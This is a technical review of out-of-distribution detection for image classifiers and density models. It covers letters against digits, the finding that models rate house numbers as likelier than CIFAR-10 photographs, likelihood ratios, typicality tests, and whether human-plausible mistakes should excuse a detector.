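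Unavoidable confusion explains only a small part of the gap. The GOOD method trains a classifier to have low confidence on a large collection of photographs and on every slightly altered version of them. Its AUROC on the same letters was 99.0%, although its training included no letters. So on this pair of datasets, at least 11 of the 12 points that the ordinary classifier lost were avoidable. Average confidence on letters also fell, from 91.5% for the ordinary classifier to 27.1% for GOOD.

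Results for individual letters only partly fit the idea of confusable inputs. GOOD had its highest average confidence on i and l, as one would expect. But its confidence on o was generally low, even though people often can't distinguish an o from a zero, and its confidence on y was surprisingly high. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on different features than people do. One such feature may be how much of the frame a character fills, which differs between EMNIST and MNIST.

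Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, tested more detectors on the same pair. Their method starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each digit into eight numbers and then reconstructs it. They use it to produce artificial outliers, either by shifting a digit image in directions where real digits hardly vary or by decoding unusual combinations of the eight numbers. They then train a classifier on the ten digits plus an eleventh class for the outliers, and use the probability of that class as the OOD score.

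They compared it with six other detectors. One is ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, which rescales the logits and slightly alters each input before taking the softmax. Two others run the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off (dropout) and measure either its average prediction or how much the runs disagree. Another, the confident classifier, learns to be uncertain about outliers from a different generator.

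| Detector | FPR95 on letters | AUROC on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an outlier class | 1.6% | 99.6% |
| Dropout, disagreement | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| Dropout, average prediction | 24.5% | 94.6% |
| ODIN | 25.7% | 94.4% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 28.0% | 93.6% |
| Confident classifier | 31.0% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis score, one layer | 31.2% | 93.2% |

Six of the detectors have AUROCs between 93% and 95%, close to the overlap model's 94.2%, but their FPR95 shows that not all of their errors are unavoidable. The letters O, I and L make up 11.5% of the test set, so a detector that accepted every one of them would get only 11.5 percentage points of FPR95 from them. For maximum softmax probability, the remaining 16.5 points, or 59% of its false positives, must come from other letters. Across the six detectors, O, I and L can account for at most 37% to 52% of the false positives.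 Confusable letters could still form a clear majority, but only if there are more than three of them. For example, a badly written S can look like a 5, and a Z like a 2.

The classifier with an outlier class, by contrast, does better than would be possible if three letters were fully confusable with digits. It accepts 95% of digits and 1.6% of letters, so, ignoring sampling error, d must be at least 0.934 and the overlap at most 6.6%, whereas three such letters would make the overlap 11.5%. Either the letters are less confusable than the example assumes, or the detector uses a difference between the two datasets that is unrelated to the shape of the characters.

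Another experiment by Vernekar and colleagues points to the second explanation. They trained the same kind of detector on the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on the digits 5 to 9, which went through the same conversion. Its FPR95 was 23.0%, slightly worse than ODIN's 20.4% and maximum softmax probability's 18.2%. On EMNIST letters, the same detector's FPR95 was only 3.7%. A person would find it easier to tell a 7 from the digits 0 to 4 than an O from a zero, so the detector probably relied on something that differs between MNIST and EMNIST. Many of the artificial outliers differ from real digits mainly in the background pixels. Training on them could make a classifier sensitive to ink near the edge of the frame, and EMNIST characters extend closer to that edge than MNIST digits do. No experiment in the paper isolates this cue, so this explanation is a guess.

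### How much letters and digits overlap

Classifiers trained on both letters and digits offer a more direct estimate of the overlap, because a letter that they still classify as a digit is likely to be ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues trained simple networks on the full EMNIST data and found that the lower-case l, the digit 1 and the letter i remained a major source of errors, even after merging similar upper- and lower-case letters. They thought that better classifiers might separate some of these characters.

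Cohen and colleagues cite results from a stronger system, a committee of seven deep networks that Cireşan and colleagues used on a similar version of the data. The committee misclassified 0.81% of digits when the only options were digits, and 7.58% of letters when the only options were letters. On digits and letters together, with similar upper- and lowercase letters merged, it misclassified 8.21%.

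If half of the test characters were digits, the two separate error rates would average 4.2%, and the other 4.0 percentage points would come from mixing up letters and digits. With equal numbers of each, even the best possible classifier confuses the two at a rate of (1 − d)/2. The overlap, 1 − d, would therefore be about 8%, as if two of the 26 letters were indistinguishable from digits.

The estimate depends heavily on the mix of characters. In the test set that NIST recommends, 71% of the characters are digits. If the committee's results came from that set, the same calculation puts letter–digit confusion at 5.4 percentage points and the overlap at up to 19%, or about five letters. An imperfect committee also makes avoidable errors, which inflate both figures. The full dataset contains more of the letters that are common in English, so i, l, o and s count for more than they would in a balanced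 test. Three fully confusable letters is a reasonable assumption for an example, but these data can't confirm it.

### A count of false positives by letter

The prediction that confusable letters account for most false positives is about likelihood-based detectors, but most of the detectors above use a classifier's confidence. Harang and Rudd (2018), in *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks*, provide a count for a likelihood-based detector. They trained a flow on EMNIST digits, with a separate output for each digit, and used the highest of the ten log-likelihoods as the score. The test set of about 110,000 digits and letters also came from EMNIST, so the detector could not benefit from the difference in framing between EMNIST and MNIST.

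Harang and Rudd set the threshold so that the detector accepted 25% of the letters. Lower-case l made up 17% of these false positives and capital I another 12%. The letters t, O and S made up roughly 9% each, bringing the total for all five to about 56%. The t was mostly mistaken for a 1 or a 7, the O for a zero and the S for a 5. They concluded that most errors came from easily confused classes and that evaluations should separate "clear errors" from "plausible mistakes".

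The count supports the prediction for l in particular. The detector accepts a quarter of all letters, and l makes up 17% of these false positives, or about 4% of all the letters tested. In English, l also makes up about 4% of letters, and letter counts in the full EMNIST data roughly follow English, so the detector probably accepted nearly every l.

The case for t, O and S is weaker. In English text, t makes up about 9% of letters, o nearly 8% and s about 6%. Their shares of the false positives are therefore not much higher than their shares of the test letters, so the detector may have accepted them only slightly more often than an average letter. This comparison is rough because the English frequencies combine upper and lower case, while the count separates them. But we can't tell how often the detector accepts a letter from its share of the errors unless we also know how many examples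 of it were in the test.

The detector was also weak, with an AUROC of 73.3%. The overlap model gives 94.2% for three confusable letters, so the detector must have ranked many unambiguous letters above digits. Harang and Rudd note that training was sometimes unstable and that convolutional layers, the standard choice for images, would probably have improved the result. They trained the flow to classify digits as well as to learn density, so its scores may differ from those of a model that learns density alone.

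The result also depends on the threshold. If the scores of digits and letters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 73.3% would accept only about 58% of the digits when it accepted 25% of the letters. To accept 95% of the digits, it would have to accept about 78% of the letters. Since it already accepted almost every l at the stricter threshold, nearly all of the additional errors would be other letters, and l's share of the errors would fall from 17% to about 5%. For this detector, the majority that Harang and Rudd found at their strict threshold might well disappear at the threshold that FPR95 uses. Their count therefore does not test the overlap model's 93% share, which is a prediction about a detector that rejects other letters almost perfectly.

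## When likelihood accepts inputs that nobody would confuse

Density models wrongly accept some inputs that nobody would confuse with their training data, as well as look-alikes such as O and l. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. This is the main counterexample to the claim that look-alikes cause most false positives.

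### House numbers and digits

Nalisnick and colleagues reported the effect in 2018 in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a leading flow at the time, on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on FashionMNIST. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension (BPD), which for an image with D pixel values is

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / D.

A lower value means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | BPD on its own test images | BPD on unrelated images |
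|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This difference in average log-likelihood corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted upward, so a few odd images can't explain the gap.

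The same thing happened with a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also gave SVHN house numbers the higher likelihood. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped. But a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

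*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how badly this affects detection. A newer version of PixelCNN had an AUROC of 9.5% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 8.9% for FashionMNIST against MNIST, where chance is 50%. The overlap model cannot produce such numbers, because its AUROC of 1 − e/2 is at least 50% even if every OOD input is confusable. Hardly any SVHN house numbers look like CIFAR-10 photographs, so the overlap model would predict an AUROC close to 100% for that pair.

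### Why simple images score high

The average number of bits that a model p_θ needs for images from a distribution Q has two parts:

average cost = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p_θ).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is the expected negative log-likelihood under a perfect model of Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the increase from using p_θ instead. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses a decomposition of this kind, from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, to show how OOD images can receive higher average log-likelihoods than ID images. If the OOD images have low entropy, their expected negative log-likelihood can be lower than that of ID images even when the model fits them poorly.

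The Glow results show roughly how large each part is. House numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension to encode under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a Glow trained on SVHN, so their unfamiliarity adds about 0.33 bits. But CIFAR-10 photographs take 3.464 bits even under their own model, 1.41 more than house numbers take under theirs. House numbers are so much simpler that the penalty for unfamiliarity doesn't make up the difference. These figures are estimates, since neither model is perfect.

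Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, traced this simplicity to local pixel patterns, such as smooth patches, that occur in all natural images. They built a crude likelihood using only the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbourhood. Its ranking of images correlated with Glow's at more than 0.83. For Glow models limited to patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlations with the full model's ranking were above 0.95.

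Glow models ranked images almost identically whether they were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or Tiny Images, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. If local patterns dominate the likelihood, a smoother dataset should score higher whatever the model was trained on, and two equally smooth datasets should be hard to tell apart. Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 51.7%, which fits the second prediction.

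The type of network also contributes. Glow normally uses convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers and trained the model on FashionMNIST. It was a worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC against MNIST rose from 15% to 81%.

Ren and colleagues found a similar cause for the FashionMNIST failure. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits have more black background than clothes do, so they score higher. A model of bacterial DNA had the same problem. Its likelihood depended heavily on how many bases were G or C, and its AUROC for detecting new kinds of bacteria was only 62.6%.

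Low contrast has the same effect as smoothness. If a model's density is a bell curve with variance σ², and the OOD data have the same mean but a smaller variance s², their average log density is higher than the ID data's by (σ² − s²)/(2σ²). Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar expression for a restricted version of Glow, and found that SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance in all three colour channels. If this explanation is right, moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and in their experiments it did. But their derivation is only a crude approximation for a full-sized network.

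### Whether a perfect model would do the same

These experiments show that trained models assign high density to images of house numbers, but they don't show whether the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is also high there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggested that an input can have high density without being typical.

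Their example is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √d from it. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, the shell is about 55 units from the centre, and the density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than on the shell. Samples almost never land near the centre because that region has so little volume. If house numbers occupy a similarly small region, a model can give them high density and still never generate one. A detector should then be able to catch them by rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

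Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the models estimate the density incorrectly. If the true density were positive at house numbers, sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would eventually produce one, which they find implausible. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

They also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Consider a long series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The single most probable series is all heads, but the typical set contains only series with about 75% heads. If we swap one of those for the all-heads series, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't be a reason to exclude the all-heads series.

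Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath use an example to show that a tiny error can make a model assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to ID images. Suppose there are a million possible ID images, each with a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 OOD images with a probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each ID image now has. Yet the average ID log-likelihood falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are still ID images. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough.

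If they are right, a better density model would solve the problem without a new score. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found that training a PixelCNN to give low likelihood to chosen OOD images did not make it worse on ID images. So there are models that avoid the failure on those images, but ordinary training doesn't find them. However, a better model would still accept a letter O that matches a zero.

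*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, by Le Lan and Dinh, blames density itself. If we relabel every input x by an invertible function f, its density changes by the amount that f stretches the space around it:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|.

For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If we record x² instead, every point has density 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell points apart. If we record x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and 0.1 has 81 times the density of 0.9. The data are the same in all three cases. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density can identify anomalies only with further assumptions about which representation to use. By this argument, changing the representation can improve detection or ruin it, even with a perfect model.

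Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an impossible input stays impossible however we relabel it. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the density is positive everywhere. Both this dispute and the one over typicality therefore depend on whether house numbers have exactly zero density among CIFAR-10 photographs. The evidence about local patterns holds either way and best explains the measured scores.

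### Likelihood ratios

One repair is to subtract the part of the likelihood that comes from the background. Ren and colleagues assume that an image consists of a background x_B and a meaningful part x_S, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). They train a second model, p_θ₀, on copies of the training images in which they have replaced some pixels, typically 10% to 20%, with random values. The noise destroys shapes but mostly preserves the background statistics. If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels:

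log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x) ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S).

This is Bishop's likelihood ratio with the background model in place of the uniform alternative. It raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of noise using other OOD datasets, which someone building a detector may not have.

Schirrmeister and colleagues instead divided by the likelihood under a Glow model trained on Tiny Images, a large and varied collection. They also tested the method from *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), which uses an image compressor such as PNG as the second model. This method assigns a background likelihood of 2^(−L(x)) to an image x that compresses to L(x) bits. The table shows the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. LSUN consists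 of photographs of scenes.

| Score | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 8.8% | 69.3% | 51.7% |
| Ratio to PNG | 75.4% | 83.6% | 57.3% |
| Ratio to Tiny Images model | 93.9% | 89.2% | 66.8% |
| Likelihood from Glow's last stage only | 92.9% | 82.8% | 60.0% |
| Plain likelihood, trained with outliers | 95.5% | 94.9% | 84.9% |

The fourth score uses only the contribution of the last of Glow's three stages, which captures overall shapes better than fine texture. The fifth score comes from a model whose training also penalised high likelihoods on Tiny Images.

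These repairs remove most of the clear errors on house numbers. They help much less on CIFAR-100, except when the training includes outliers. That result may overstate the benefit of training with outliers, because CIFAR-100 comes from Tiny Images, so the outliers were unusually similar to the test images. The remaining errors on CIFAR-100 are not mostly plausible mistakes. Few people would mistake an oak tree or an orange for one of CIFAR-10's animals or vehicles, so an AUROC of 66.8% must still reflect many clear errors.

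A ratio can also create clear errors where plain likelihood worked well. With SVHN as the ID dataset, dividing by PNG lowered Glow's AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 74.4%. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports a similar trade-off for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. The likelihood ratio raised its AUROC against MNIST from 16.5% to 86.4%, but lowered it against SVHN from 99.8% to 54.6%.

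Likelihood ratios don't help with plausible mistakes, because discounting the background can't separate an O from a zero that has the same background and shape. The limit is milder in the DNA results, where the ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, but bacteria genetically closer to the training classes tended to remain harder to detect.

### Typicality tests

A typicality test accepts inputs whose likelihood is close to the training average. For a batch of M inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues accept the batch if

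|−(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − Ĥ| ≤ ε,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. They choose ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out ID data and measuring how far their averages stray from Ĥ.

The test works well on large enough batches. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected every batch of ten house numbers, but only 42% of batches of two. For one trained on FashionMNIST, it rejected every batch of ten MNIST digits, but only 14% of batches of two. But most detectors have to judge one input at a time, and this test judges the batch as a whole. A batch of only handwritten 1s is unusual for MNIST, although every image in it is ID.

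The test also fails when OOD inputs have ordinary likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothes gave NotMNIST's typeface letters almost the same likelihoods as the clothes, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letters. Nobody would confuse a letter with a shirt, so accepting the other batches was a clear error. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images.

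A typicality test therefore rejects only the clear errors whose likelihoods are unusual. It doesn't help with plausible mistakes either, since an O with the likelihood of an ordinary zero passes. If a vertical stroke has an unusually high likelihood, the test may reject an l, but then it also rejects every 1 that looks the same.

### Density in feature space and newer models

The failure has survived the move to diffusion models, which learn to produce images by gradually removing noise. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it still gave SVHN the higher likelihood. They then passed each image through an encoder E, a network that turns it into a list of features z = E(x), and trained a diffusion model on the features. The rule becomes:

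accept x as ID if log p(z) ≥ τ.

With features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, images of house numbers mostly received lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, probably because a classifier's features depend more on what an image shows than on how smooth it is.

The results depend heavily on the encoder. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, the average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 93.2% using features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on 142 million images. With MAE, also trained without labels, the average was 63.8%, and the AUROC on the nature photographs of iNaturalist was only 41.4%. A simpler method, which measures the distance to the nearest training features, reached 93.1% with DINOv2. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the features rather than the diffusion model.

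Estimating density in feature space can remove many clear errors, but not plausible mistakes, because identical images have identical features. More generally, no encoder can increase the total variation distance d between ID and OOD data, so it can't raise the limits on TPR and AUROC that follow from overlap. An encoder may even make detection harder by giving the same features to images that people can easily tell apart.

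Better density models may not help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) starts from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaces its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As the covariance changes, the model fits the ID data worse, but its detection steadily improves. The paper also reports that a large diffusion model, the Diffusion Transformer, can fail catastrophically at detection.

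Work from 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved for plain likelihood and proposes new scores. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) test the noise that a flow produces from an image. ID images become what looks like random noise, while OOD images become noise with unusual patterns that the flow's likelihood doesn't reveal. The method works on single images, and they report that it does not favour simple ones. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* changes the entropy of OOD inputs and reports that this restores the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises ratios and typicality tests for reducing a model to one or a few numbers, and uses likelihoods from many parts of the model to judge batches.

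### Using letters to find the cause

Overlap and faulty models both produce false positives, and counting them by letter can show which is responsible, while the total can't. In the three-letter example from the previous section, the detector accepted 308 of 2,600 letters, and 285 of those were O, I or L. Another detector might accept about 12% of every letter, which would give about the same total and the same FPR95. Overlap explains most of the first detector's errors but few of the second's. If a detector accepts many K's and X's, which hardly anyone would take for digits, the fault is in the model.

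Each letter's acceptance rate is more useful than its share of the errors, with upper and lower case counted separately. A hundred examples of each letter in each case are enough for a first look, because a measured rate of 12% then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points and is easy to distinguish from 95%.

The letter l is poor evidence, however, because both explanations predict that a detector will accept it. It looks like a 1, and it also consists of a single thin stroke on a black background, which is the kind of image that likelihood favours. Letters for which the two explanations disagree are more informative:

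| | Can pass for a digit | Looks like no digit |
|---|---|---|
| **Little ink** | l, I | L, V |
| **More ink** | O, B | K, M |

If overlap is the cause, the detector should accept the letters in the left column (a B can look like an 8). If the cause is a bias towards simple images, it should accept those in the top row. High acceptance rates in every cell suggest that the detector is weak in general.

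This casts some doubt on Harang and Rudd's count, in which l seemed to stand out far more than O. Overlap alone should have raised the rate for O about as much as for l, so a bias towards simple shapes may explain part of the result. Comparing l's and O's with digits that use the same amount of ink would test this directly.

A model may accept a K only because a few badly written digits have lowered the 95% threshold so much that the K passes with a score below almost every digit. But if Ks score higher than the average digit, the model has the same problem as a CIFAR-10 model that ranks house numbers above photographs.

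## What makes a mistake plausible, and whether that excuses it

A false positive is a plausible mistake if informed people, shown only that input, would often judge it in-distribution (ID) too. Otherwise it is a clear error. The distinction is easy to apply to handwriting, because most readers know that an l can pass for a 1 and that a K can't. With photographs, someone has to look at the false positives and work out why the detector accepted them.

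### The most ID-like images for a 2021 detector

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for CIFAR-10 images and a model trained on CIFAR-100. Their model was a Vision Transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. It had already been trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories, before they trained it further on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis score, it reached an AUROC of 96.2%, up from a previous best of about 85%. The scores are now dated, but the images show several kinds of error that don't depend on the model's age.

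ImageNet-21k covers so many animals and vehicles that this network's first round of training probably included CIFAR-10 classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes. The CIFAR-10 classes were OOD only in the sense that CIFAR-100 doesn't include them.

Fort and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their Mahalanobis distance from the CIFAR-100 classes and paired each of the closest with the CIFAR-100 image that had the most similar features. The top two were a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat and a kangaroo that it labels as a deer. Next came automobiles and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars. When they did the same with SVHN house numbers, the closest images were mainly wiggly 2s, 5s and 6s that looked like worms. One number on a deep blue background looked like a cloud.

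The paper concludes that the mistakes made sense to a human. That is fair for the images it shows, but these come from the very top of the ranking, and the paper doesn't count how many of the other errors were equally understandable. The presentation also makes the mistakes look more natural, because a curved 2 looks more like a worm when it is right beside a picture of one. A stricter test would mix the accepted images with real CIFAR-100 images and ask people to judge them without knowing the detector's answer.

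### One person's score on the same task

One member of Fort and colleagues' team also tried the task. A program showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, and the team member clicked on those that belonged to CIFAR-10. Over three sessions, this person judged 3,780 images with an average AUROC of 95.9%.

The result looks like a tie with the detector's 96.2%, but the two numbers measure different things. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and for such answers AUROC is just the average of two rates:

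AUROC = (share of ID images accepted + share of OOD images rejected) / 2.

If Fort and colleagues computed the person's AUROC from the clicks alone, as their description suggests, the person's average error rate was 4.1%, or about 155 of the 3,780 images. The detector gives a graded score, which usually means more errors at the same AUROC. At the threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also flagged 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images, so its two error rates (5% and 18.7%) averaged 11.9%.

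The person also had the easier version of the task because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to remember, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained the network on CIFAR-10 instead, its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 98.5%, and its average error rate at the corresponding threshold was 5.9%. A different threshold might lower the detector's error rates a little, but the person probably still made fewer mistakes than the detector in both directions.

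One person is a small sample, and Fort and colleagues don't claim that 95.9% is the best people can do. This person worked from the class names, without looking at training images first. Some of the 155 or so errors may also come from the labels. Someone who correctly declines to click on the fox labelled "cat", for example, is marked wrong. CIFAR-100 also has a pickup truck class, which makes up 1% of its test images. Clicking on all of them as trucks would account for about half a percentage point of the 4.1%.

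More importantly, an overall error rate doesn't show which images the person got wrong. Plausibility is a property of a single image, so we would need several people's answers for each image to know whether people accept the same automobiles that the detector accepted.

### Four causes of a plausible-looking mistake

The images in the failure analysis have different causes, and some of them are not mistakes by the detector at all.

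One cause of plausible mistakes is a wrong label. Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the two top-ranked images are in-distribution for a model trained on CIFAR-100, and the detector was right to accept them. Careful cleaning of the test set would remove this contamination.

A mistake can also be plausible because class definitions overlap. Fort and colleagues found that CIFAR-10's automobile class and CIFAR-100's bus class both include many vans. People can agree that a picture shows a van but have no rule for whether a van counts as a bus, so a written definition would help where a sharper photograph wouldn't.

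In other cases the image doesn't contain enough information to determine its class. A perfectly round character might be the letter O or a zero, and a vehicle shown at 32 × 32 pixels might be a large car or a small bus. There is a right answer, but people need more than the image to find it, such as the rest of the word or a larger photograph.

The street numbers that look like worms do so by chance, and the picture usually contains enough to tell the two apart, such as flat lettering or part of a neighbouring digit. Someone looking for the hundred CIFAR-100 classes might well say "worm", but would probably say "number" if asked whether it was a worm or a number.

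Asking people both questions is a practical way to tell whether an image resembles another class by chance or lacks the information needed to classify it. The image contained that information if people's answers improve greatly once they know the alternative, and probably lacked it if they remain split, as they would for a round O.

| Cause | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Fox labelled as a cat | Correcting the label |
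| Overlapping definitions | Van in both "automobile" and "bus" | A rule for where each class ends |
| Image does not settle the class | Round O | The rest of the word |
| Chance resemblance | House number that looks like a worm | Considering "number" as an answer |

Different objects can produce the same picture. For example, the low resolution of the CIFAR datasets makes it harder to tell a bus from a streetcar, even when the definitions of the two are clear.

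### Ambiguity between two ID classes

A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is also ambiguous, but it is ID because it is a digit either way. A detector that flags it as OOD makes an error.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset of ambiguous digits. They combined it with ordinary MNIST to form Dirty-MNIST and treated all of it as ID. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. Epistemic uncertainty is high for unfamiliar inputs and falls when the model has seen similar ones, but more training data doesn't reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

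In one experiment, the entropy of the softmax probabilities separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. But it could take any value on FashionMNIST clothes, so it couldn't separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The density of the network's features did separate them, but only for a network whose training kept different inputs from collapsing onto the same features. Feature density didn't separate them in two simpler networks.

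The round O shows why the two kinds of ambiguity need different treatment. Suppose a classifier gives the ambiguous digit a 50% probability of being a 4 and 50% of being a 9, and gives the O a 97% probability of being a 0. A detector that uses maximum softmax probability will then flag the digit before the O, although the digit is ID and the O is OOD.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, finds the same confusion in larger models. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Classifiers are uncertain how to label these images, although all of them are ID. When the ID set contained only such images, uncertainty-based scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, the classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are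 OOD, as they were about ID images.

### The argument for excusing plausible mistakes

It seems unfair to penalise a detector for an error that people would make too. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. People also make these mistakes.
2. The input therefore lacks the information needed to avoid them.
3. No detector could therefore do better.
4. The mistakes should therefore not count against a detector.

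For a round O that matches real zeros, the first three steps hold. For most other images at least one step is doubtful.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

The first step needs evidence about individual images, because people and detectors can have similar error rates and still fail on different inputs. If two people each misjudge 100 of 1,000 images at random, they will share about ten errors. If they share 80, something about those images must be misleading. Only overlap well above chance supports the claim that an input is confusing.

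*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in this way, using an existing dataset in which people and models identify objects from 16 categories in distorted images, for example with lower contrast or added noise. All the images show familiar classes, so they would count as in-distribution on most benchmarks. The paper instead defines near and far by how much a distortion lowers people's accuracy.

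They first convert each accuracy a into a logit, ln[a/(1 − a)], and then compute

Δ = (average logit with distortion − average logit without) / standard deviation without.

For example, if people identify 95% of clear images and 80% of distorted ones, the logits are 2.94 and 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is about −3.1. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores of all the distortions and used it to sort the distortions into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance in the extreme group.

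In the near group, people tended to fail on the same images. When two people were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues call the cause a "false lead", meaning that the distortion hides the true class and suggests a specific wrong one. Under stronger distortions, people's mistakes had less in common.

Some false leads misled models too, which partly supports the first step. But whether one person misclassified an image predicted other people's answers better than it predicted any model's. Models that combine images and language matched people most consistently. In the near group, convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. In the far group, the transformers matched people better.

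These experiments didn't involve new classes, so they don't directly show how people would judge a CIFAR-10 automobile. But they make it risky to infer from a few understandable errors that a detector generally fails where people do. Fort and colleagues' detector was a vision transformer, the type of model whose errors resembled people's least under mild distortion.

### Whether the image lacks the information

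People also make mistakes when an image contains enough information to classify it correctly. They may be tired or unaware of the alternative, or may not know where a class ends. The second step doesn't account for these explanations.

The strongest evidence against it comes from another experiment by Fort and colleagues. They kept the features of the transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a simple linear classifier on top of them. It had 110 outputs, one for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each CIFAR-10 class, and learned the latter from a few labelled examples. The score was the total probability of the ID classes:

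s(x) = Σ_{c=1}^{100} p(c|x).

Giving a model examples of OOD inputs in this way is a form of outlier exposure. The table shows how AUROC changed with the number of examples. For comparison with the person's 4.1%, it also gives a rough average error rate at the best threshold, assuming that ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Examples per OOD class | AUROC | Rough error rate |
|---|---|---|
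| None (Mahalanobis score) | 96.2% | 10% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.46% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.67% | 3% |

One example per class, or ten pictures in total, removed about two-thirds of the gap between the original AUROC and 100%. Ten examples per class removed about 86% of it. The features were the same throughout, so they must already have contained information that distinguished most of the confusing images but that the Mahalanobis score did not use.

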